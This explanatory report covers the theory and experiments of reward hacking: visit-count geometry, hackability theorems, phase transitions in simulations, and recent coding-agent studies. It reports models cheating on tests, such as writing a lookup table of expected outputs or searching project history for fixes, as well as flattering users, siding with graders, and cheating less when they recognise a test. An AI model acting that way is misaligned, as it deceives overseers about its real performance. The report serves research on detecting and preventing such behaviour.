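# Formal theory of reward hacking and sudden capability effects: is there an unavoidable barrier?

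## What reward hacking is, and what an unavoidable barrier would mean

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores highly on the measure used to train it but does badly at what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers can seldom put everything they care about into a number, so the reward they choose usually omits something or weighs something wrongly. This may create an unavoidable barrier, meaning that any imperfect reward eventually leads to hacking in a capable enough system, however careful its designers are. Hacking may instead be a risk that depends on the reward, the system and the amount of training, and that careful designers can avoid.

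An everyday case occurred in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated kind of response more likely. The update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes also favour the more agreeable answer. The clicks were probably not the whole cause, because OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.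 Tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

### Agents, policies and return

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. The agent also receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action. In the simplest and most studied setting, the Markov decision process, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

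A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may assign probabilities to actions ("in this state, turn left seven times in ten"), and it is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, which is the policy's return. Most theoretical work discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value.

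Reward hacking involves two rewards in one environment: the true reward, which captures what the designers want, and the proxy reward, the imperfect score used in training. Every policy therefore has two returns, and problems start when they diverge. In a theoretical paper or a simulation, researchers define both rewards and can compare them. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a formula for the true reward. OpenAI, for example, had clicks and test scores but no measure of whether a conversation had helped the user.

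### Visit counts and their geometry

A policy is a rule, which is awkward to treat geometrically, so theorists describe it by its visit counts, also called its occupancy measure. For each state s and action a, the visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, with a visit at step t counted as γ^t instead of 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in one state and repeats one action forever has a count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that action. Every policy's counts add up to 1/(1 − γ).

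Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the return J of a policy in terms of these counts:

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), summed over every state s and action a.

Each time the agent takes action a in state s, it collects R(s, a), discounted by the same factor as the visit. Adding these amounts step by step, as the definition of return does, gives the same total as grouping them by state and action. The return is therefore the sum of each discounted visit count times its reward. If a policy has a count of 3 for an action worth 2 and a count of 4 for an action worth 0.5, its return is 6 + 2 = 8. This sum is the dot product of the list of counts, which describes how the agent behaves, and the list of rewards, which describes what the designers value. Geometrically, a policy is a point, a reward is a direction, and the return measures how far the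 point lies along that direction. A true reward and a proxy are two directions along which to measure the same set of points.

An agent can act in a state only as often as it reaches that state, so not every list of numbers belongs to the set. For each state, the counts of all actions must add up to the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states, including that state itself. These conditions are linear equations. Together with the requirement that no count be negative, they define a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents or holes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that this polytope is the convex hull of the points of the deterministic policies, meaning the smallest convex shape that contains them all. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a proof that those points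 are exactly its corners. Maximising an ordinary reward over the polytope is a linear programme, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) notes, and a linear programme of this kind always has a solution at a corner. So however far training raises an agent's proxy reward, some deterministic policy earns at least as much of that reward as any randomised policy.

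The set of achievable visit counts is convex, so the point halfway between two achievable points is also achievable, but generally not by averaging the two policies' action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway. Averaging "always go left" and "always go right" at each step produces an agent that moves back and forth, whereas the halfway point in visit counts corresponds to tossing a coin once and always going in the chosen direction. An agent that starts in the middle can match those counts without memory by choosing a direction at random there and then always walking away from the middle.

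An invented example, which appears in none of these papers, is small enough to draw. An agent makes a single decision among three actions, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0.4, 1 and 0. With only one decision to make, the visit counts are simply the probabilities of the three actions. They cannot be negative and they add up to 1, so every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". The true return is

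0.4 × p(A) + 1 × p(B) + 0 × p(C).

An agent that chooses uniformly at random is at the centre of the triangle and earns (0.4 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.467, which is more than the 0.4 it would earn by always choosing A. Policies with equal returns lie on straight lines across the triangle. For example, the line through corner A meets the opposite edge at the point where the agent picks B 40 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent.

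### Capability and optimisation pressure

Capability is what an agent can find and do. Optimisation pressure is how far training pushes the agent's policy towards the maximum of the proxy. In the example, suppose the proxy scores A highest, B next and C lowest, and the agent cannot do A at first, so its triangle shrinks to the edge between B and C. Along that edge the proxy and the true reward agree, and full pressure takes the agent to B, for a true return of 1. Once the agent can do A, the same full pressure takes it to A, and its true return falls to 0.4. The change in capability added a corner to the shape, whereas a change in pressure would only have moved the agent within it.

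The literature does not always separate optimization pressure from capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define "optimization power" as the effective search space of policies open to the agent, which depends on model size, training steps, action space and observation space. Training steps seem to be a form of pressure, while finer actions and better observations are forms of capability. Model size is probably some of each, since a larger network can represent more policies and may also reach a higher proxy reward in the same number of steps. Karwowski and colleagues define pressure separately. In one of their two methods, they add a bonus for randomness to the reward and vary its size. A very large bonus leaves the policy close to random, and as the bonus shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the proxy's optimum. The environment and the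 available policies stay fixed.

Optimisation pressure and capability have different remedies. A designer can stop training a very capable agent early, or penalise it for straying from familiar behaviour, without making it less capable. A result about one therefore does not automatically apply to the other. The two are easy to confuse because more of either usually raises the proxy return, and a laboratory that builds a larger model tends to train it for longer as well.

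### What "unavoidable" could mean

"Reward hacking is unavoidable" can mean at least three different things, about existence, occurrence and severity, and evidence for one may not support another.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some policy has a higher return than another under one reward but a lower return under the other. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, while the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. The proxy misranks these two policies, so the rewards are hackable. Yet a robot that starts out cleaning nothing and learns to clean the attic improves on both rewards. A misranked pair does harm only if training moves the agent from the better policy to the worse one. *Imperfect World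 Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes reward hacking as "inevitable" on large sets of policies, meaning that a misranked pair exists, whether or not any training run reaches it.

Whether reward hacking occurs depends on where training starts, which direction it takes and when it stops. Claiming that it occurs means claiming that ordinary training reaches the point where the true reward declines. Current coding models show how much this can vary. Their developers often reward them for passing tests, as a proxy for solving the programming task. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to find the answer, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often and how persistently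 they made them. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that did leak answers. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This variation between models suggests that the risk depends on conditions, but it does not show that any developer can reduce it to zero.

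A decline in true return can be mild or severe. A policy whose true return rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.6 has declined, but in the three-action example it still beats choosing at random. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count a case as reward hacking only when optimising a proxy leaves the true return below that of a base policy, the behaviour against which the designers judged the proxy reasonable. In their traffic simulation the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. An agent that maximises it parks its cars on the slip road so that the motorway flows freely, and the parked passengers never arrive. The true return ends far below that of ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues found such a fall in all five environments they examined, but most of these were already known cases of reward hacking,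 so the result is little evidence of how common the outcome is. A policy can also do worse than the base policy without being catastrophic. Always choosing A, for example, earns 0.4, against 0.467 for choosing at random.

If training raises the proxy return but leaves the true return lower than at the start, a decline has occurred, and the policies before and after training are a misranked pair. But a misranked pair can exist without a decline or a bad result. Showing that a barrier is unavoidable therefore takes much more than showing that misranked pairs exist. One would have to show that every proxy a designer could realistically write down leads to serious decline under every way of training that is still worth doing.

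Three papers supply most of the formal and experimental groundwork. Skalse and colleagues define hackability and prove that, when an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is trivial. Their theorem shows only that hacking is possible, and they note that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry of visit counts to explain Goodharting, in which true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation pressure on the proxy increases. They also derive a rule for stopping before the fall, which requires a bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward. The study by Pan and colleagues is experimental and contains no theorem. They trained agents of varying capability on nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments and measured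 the true reward. In some settings they found phase transitions, levels of capability at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply.

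## Experiments on agent capability and sudden drops in true reward

If more capable agents hack more, a proxy that works today may fail with a better agent. Pan and colleagues tested this in four simulations by holding each proxy fixed and varying the agent. In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, where a slip road joins a motorway or where the road narrows from four lanes to one. In the COVID simulation, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing each day, and sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulation, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In Riverraid, an Atari game, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

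The nine proxies contain three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error measures a goal by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with a scope error measures a goal over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

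| Simulation | Proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell as networks grew | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
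| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases they found a phase transition.

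### What the larger networks did

On the slip road, with average speed as the proxy, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could join, the same failure that Laidlaw and colleagues found. Stopping can give a higher average speed than merging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges and everyone slows from 25 to 22 metres per second, the average speed is 22. If it stays put, 19 cars travel at 25 and one at 0, so the average is 23.75, even though the waiting car never reaches its destination.

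Stopping is simple enough that even a tiny network could presumably represent the rule "always brake". So the larger networks probably learned a policy that the smaller ones could also have represented but did not find in training.

The COVID and glucose failures are less alarming. In both, the proxy omitted a goal, but one could reasonably prefer the "hacked" policy. The larger COVID network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost true reward because restrictions are politically damaging when the public sees few signs of illness. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the true reward there measures the expected cost to a patient who is short of money. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32,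 so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. Even so, the larger networks' treatment cost more.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of capability, each in one simulation. With the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm. In the traffic simulation, rounding the agent's accelerations less coarsely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. In the COVID simulation, more testing, which gives the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In these last two cases, the agents moved between policies with about the same proxy reward but different true rewards, rather than hacking by getting better at the proxy, as in the usual picture. When a proxy scores a good policy and a bad one equally, training on it does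 not favor the good one.

### Proxies that held up, and correlation

One Riverraid proxy rewarded a "pacifist" run, in which the plane survives as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score. Both rewards rose with network size, even though they seem to require opposite behaviour, because larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, which earns a high pacifist reward for doing nothing. The proxy was therefore exploitable, but greater capability did not generally lead agents to exploit it.

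Hacking occurred even when the proxy reward was highly correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy, very early in training and again at the point of highest proxy reward. Training lowered the correlation, but it usually stayed high. Only the average-speed proxy on the slip road had a negative correlation. A positive correlation is only weak evidence against hacking because it compares runs of a single policy, whereas hacking involves a change from one policy to another. The correlation was still informative, since the most strongly correlated pairs of rewards showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

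### Detecting the drop

Pan and colleagues built a detection task, Polynomaly, for designers who cannot observe the true reward. It uses policies of different sizes from the traffic and COVID simulations. A detector receives a trusted policy, which humans have found acceptable, and must judge whether an unknown policy is problematic. The baseline detectors run the unknown policy, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy at regular intervals, and compute a score from the differences.

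Detectors are judged by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. Every baseline detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five subtasks. One scored 88.9 per cent on the narrowing road but 45.2 per cent on COVID, while another scored 88.1 per cent on COVID but 57.1 per cent on the traffic proxy with the scope error.

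These percentages are based on few policies. The COVID subtask has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which makes 42 pairs, so 45.2 per cent means 19 pairs in the right order and 88.1 per cent means 37. Because the detectors measure how far a policy is from the trusted one, they can also mistake a better policy for a problematic one, and more data would not fix this.

### How much the term "phase transition" claims

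Pan and colleagues use "phase transition" more loosely than physicists do, for a drop they saw on a plot of reward against network size. In physics, theory relates water's freezing temperature to other measurable quantities, such as pressure. Pan and colleagues had no equation to predict where a drop would come, and they found each one by training agents on both sides of it. The geometry of visit counts can explain why policies switch suddenly, and Wang and Huang have since conjectured a capability threshold, but neither idea was available to predict these drops.

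How sharp a drop looks also depends on how many network sizes were tested near it. Polynomaly contains 23 policies for the average-speed proxy and 13 for the COVID proxy, which are few for such wide ranges of size. There is stronger evidence for the change in behaviour than for its sharpness, since a car either joins the motorway or does not. Pan and colleagues' practical conclusion, that extrapolating from weaker agents will miss some failures, requires only a few steep drops that showed no sign in earlier results.

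Later work on language models suggests that the onset can be gradual, at least over the course of training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the start of hacking as an interval of training steps, because different reasonable thresholds put it at different steps. Even a steep collapse may be preceded by warning signs. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the true measure. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent around step 100 and then collapsed to 12 per cent, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 86 per cent. But when shown sample solutions that exploited the proxy, the model could often explain the trick before it regularly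 used such tricks itself. This signal preceded sustained hacking by about 40 training steps. However, the researchers knew what to ask about because they had planted the loopholes, an advantage a developer would not have with an unknown flaw.

Pan and colleagues built their nine proxies by hand and made them wrong on purpose, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often a careful designer's reward would fail. But a single counterexample can disprove a general claim. The slip road example shows that a plausible proxy does not always become safer as agents improve, and the pacifist run shows that a flawed proxy does not always become more dangerous.

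### Whether abler language models hack more

Size has no consistent effect on reward hacking in language models. But when Beigi and colleagues repeated their experiment at different sizes, the hacking rate rose from 8 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. They describe this as threshold-like, though a gradual increase would fit the three points about as well.

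By contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models hacked the reward less often. The models answered questions about images and had to refuse the risky ones, under a reward that scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusal. The hacking rate fell from 42.6 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent at 32 billion. Even so, a stronger model acting as judge rated 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers worse than that model's answers before reinforcement learning. When the reward also compared answers with a reference, the largest model's hacking rate was 11.9 per cent.

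Comparisons between commercial models are harder to interpret, because developers change much more than size from one model to the next. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Among the 2025 models, more capable ones generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks in one version of the benchmark. Yet newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a different set of problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent without changing its capability.

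The newest models continue the improvement that Cawley reported. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time in tests, against about 30 per cent for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. Peralice calls these results, which came from a few days' work, tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate in a test may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests.

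### What SpecBench measures

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would, and required nothing beyond the specification. Zhao and colleagues call the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate the "reward hacking gap". The gap was smaller for stronger models and grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

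The gap probably does not mostly measure hacking. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100 minus the hidden score. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is therefore nearly the same as the finding that they write better software. On one database task, a typical program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. That is a gap of 65 points, but the program may have been the best the agent could write, in which case optimising the proxy did not lower the true reward.

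An agent hacked its reward on a compiler task. During its search, it wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the expected outputs, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table, so the proxy score rose and the true score fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare and that failures to combine features were far more common.

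SpecBench also added visible tests that combined features, which should shrink the gap if a poor proxy is the cause. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The gap therefore comes partly from the tests and partly from the agents' limits. SpecBench is good evidence that passing tests overstates the quality of large programs, but weaker evidence about which models hack.

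### More training of the same model

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training, rather than comparing different models. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automatic process that scores answers) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

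The early checkpoint broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law on harmless matters of coding style. This rise is an average over 14 sets of tasks, and it was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

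Siding with the grader is not yet reward hacking, because the model still behaves well whenever the grader is right, but it makes that good behaviour depend on the grader's accuracy. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the added training may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also examined whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this could not account for the rise.

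### Why ability and training can pull in different directions

A more capable model is better at both finding exploits and earning reward honestly. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems in a setting where cheating was possible. On harder problems, both models ended up cheating. On easier ones, the more capable model kept solving the problems honestly, while the weaker one returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each round of training, both models turned to cheating sooner, so greater capability protected against cheating only while honest solutions earned reward.

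This helps to explain why the slip road and the coding results differ. A correct program passes every fair test, so a sufficiently able programmer loses no proxy reward by being honest. On the slip road, merging always gives a lower average speed than leaving one car parked beside the motorway, so better optimisation leads away from the honest policy. Zhong and colleagues' contradictory tests are like the slip road, because only cheating programs can pass them.

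More training pushes a model towards whatever behaviour scores best, whether or not it is honest. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe performance. Training widened the gap between the two across this range, apparently because the models settled early on strategies that earned reward and stopped looking for safer ones. The falling rates reported by Yao and colleagues are harder to explain, since their reward favoured refusal at every size. Perhaps larger models start with better habits and the same amount of training changes their behaviour less.

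## The proof that imperfect rewards are almost always hackable

Experiments can test only proxies that someone has built. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any imperfect proxy could be safe whatever path training takes, since that path is hard to predict.

Formally, two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. Otherwise they are unhackable, so a tie under either reward does not count as a misranking. Two rewards are equivalent on the set if they rank all its policies identically, and a reward is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same return. Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and so is any pair that includes a trivial one. A useful imperfect proxy would have to be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

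### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 rules out such a proxy on any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning one where any slight change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the region. The set of all policies contains such a region. The theorem holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as the agent can reach every state.

The proof relies on the return being linear in the visit counts. An open region of policies corresponds to an open region of visit counts, so from a policy inside it the counts can move a little way in any direction that the environment's constraints allow. Of these directions, each return has a fixed one in which it rises fastest. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are scaled to length 1, their dot product c is below 1 unless the two coincide. When they differ, a short step along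 the proxy's direction minus the true reward's direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, both in proportion to 1 − c. The policies before and after the step are therefore a misranked pair.

If the two directions coincide, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Because both returns are linear, this holds for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea, but they argue from surfaces of equal return instead of subtracting directions.

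In the three-action example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.4, 1 and 0. Let the proxy rewards be 1, 1 and 0. If the agent chooses A 20 percentage points more often, and B and C each 10 points less often, the proxy return rises by 0.1. The true return falls by 0.02, because the change in A adds 0.08 and the change in B subtracts 0.1.

Few changes to the true reward preserve its ranking of all policies. A designer can multiply it by a positive number, add a constant, or add bonuses that cancel out over time. Any other change makes the resulting proxy either hackable or trivial.

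### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

The three-action proxy is unhackable if the agent can use only the three deterministic policies, because it ties A with B and, like the true reward, ranks both above C. It becomes hackable once the agent can mix actions. Always choosing A scores higher on the proxy than choosing B 90 per cent of the time and C 10 per cent (1 against 0.9), but lower on the true reward (0.4 against 0.9).

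Corollary 2 shows that misranked pairs also occur among policies that competent training could produce. Theorem 1 still holds on the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, however small, and on the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give one action at least some fixed probability below 1. If the mixture above picks B 99.9 per cent of the time, it is nearly deterministic and within 0.001 of the best proxy return, but moving from it to "always A" still lowers the true return by 0.599.

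### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove an opposite result for finite sets of policies, which contain no open region. For any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to it (Theorem 2). The proof gradually turns the true reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. A preference must become a tie before it reverses, so the proxy at the first tie has reversed nothing and is unhackable. In the example, raising A's reward from 0.4 to 1 ties A with B and gives the proxy 1, 1, 0. Raising it to 1.01 would rank A above B and make the proxy hackable.

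*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the theorem as first published needs an extra condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, every difference in return is a multiple of the same number, so the first tie makes all policies tie and the proxy is trivial. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line. If an agent can choose only "always A" or "always B", a non-trivial proxy either agrees with the true reward about which is better or reverses it. The condition is easy to meet and leaves the theorem's main point intact.

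If the set of policies is finite and no two have the same true return, a small enough error in the reward also changes no ranking. Over the three deterministic policies, for example, A's proxy reward can be anything between 0 and 1. But this margin shrinks quickly as the number of policies grows. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, about a million. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all their returns lie between 0 and 10, so at least two differ by less than 0.00001. A tiny error could reverse the ranking of those two, though choosing the worse one would barely reduce the true return.

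A computer can represent only finitely many policies, because it stores probabilities to limited precision. This helps little in practice, because the policies are so densely packed that an unhackable proxy would have to match the true reward almost exactly.

Skalse and colleagues also study simplifications, which are proxies that turn some preferences into ties without reversing any preference or breaking any existing tie. Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite set of policies. Roughly, none exists if the true reward already ties many policies that differ in many ways. In their cleaning robot example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and a proxy that assigns 1 to every room is unhackable as long as the robot does not randomise. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic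 and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, while the true reward favours the kitchen by 3 to 2.5.

### Errors in a model of the world

Some agents plan with a world model, which predicts how likely each next state is after each action. If the model is wrong, such an agent can fail even with a perfect reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if some policy does better than another under the model but worse in the real environment.

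The proof above does not carry over directly to imperfect world models, because returns are linear in the rewards but not in the model's probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore treats the return as a function of the policy's action probabilities. This function is a ratio of two polynomials, so its behaviour in one small region determines it everywhere. If the directions of steepest increase under the model and under the real environment differ at some policy in the region, a short step from that policy produces a misranked pair. If the directions coincide throughout the region, the model and the environment rank all policies identically. The argument applies to both wrong models and wrong rewards, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

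Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models. The paper gives a task in which one policy earns the full reward in both of two states, a second earns it in only one of them, and a third earns it in neither. Every world model ranks the three policies in the same order, so no unexploitable model can rank them differently. Errors in the model are therefore harmless in this task, although the paper presents the result as bad news.

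A more useful result takes the size of the disagreement into account. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. The model and the environment cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to 101 steps. So an agent can plan safely with an imperfect model if it does not look too far ahead and its designers can tolerate small misrankings.

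### Limits of the definition

The definition of hackability does not take into account the size of the loss. If the proxy rewards in the example are 0.41, 1 and 0, only A's reward is wrong, by 0.01. This proxy is hackable by Theorem 1, but increasing its return can lower the true return by at most 0.01. The proxy 1, 1, 0 is also hackable by Theorem 1, and with it the loss can approach 0.6.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls performance detrimental if it is worse than deploying no agent at all. To be catastrophic, performance must also fall far below that level, towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but not catastrophic.

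Hackability is also symmetric, although training pushes only towards a higher proxy score. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would score badly on its proxy and very well on the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable. But the agent was never going to solve climate change, so nothing is lost when it washes the dishes instead. It is more worrying that an agent might learn a simple behaviour early in training, lead its designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon that behaviour for one with a higher proxy score.

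Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. They still conclude that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized". But a hackable reward may still be safe to optimize, because training may never reach a misranked pair of policies. They advise using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. This advice is sound even if some hackable rewards can be optimized safely, because the proxy score can rise when the true return does not.

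### Hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues count a result as hacking only if it is worse than the base policy. They define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward.

Suppose the base policy in the three-action example chooses uniformly at random. The proxy 1, 1, 0 then has a correlation of 0.80 with the true reward. Always A and always B both maximise the proxy. Always A is hacking because its true return of 0.4 is below the base policy's 0.467. Always B is not, because it earns 1. Since this definition compares a policy's true return with the base policy's, a poor base policy makes hacking easy to avoid.

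The definition leads to a guarantee. Scale each policy's visit counts to add up to 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in true return)/σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return)/σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. For each state and action, it takes the squared difference between the two counts and divides it by the base policy's count, then adds up the results. It is therefore large when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely did.

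A designer can train the agent to maximise the right-hand side, which does not require observing the true reward directly. The right-hand side is zero for the base policy, so the policy that maximises it is never worse than the base policy. In the example, that policy is an even mix of A and B. Of the policies with a proxy return of 1, this mix is the closest to random choice. The formula guarantees it a true return of at least 0.61, and it earns 0.7.

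This guarantee assumes that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. If the base policy never chose B, the guarantee would not cover a policy that does. It also assumes that the designer knows r, which depends on the unobserved true reward. If the designer overestimates r, the penalty is too weak and the guarantee fails. It also does not ensure any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy is better on both rewards, but the right-hand side never rises above zero.

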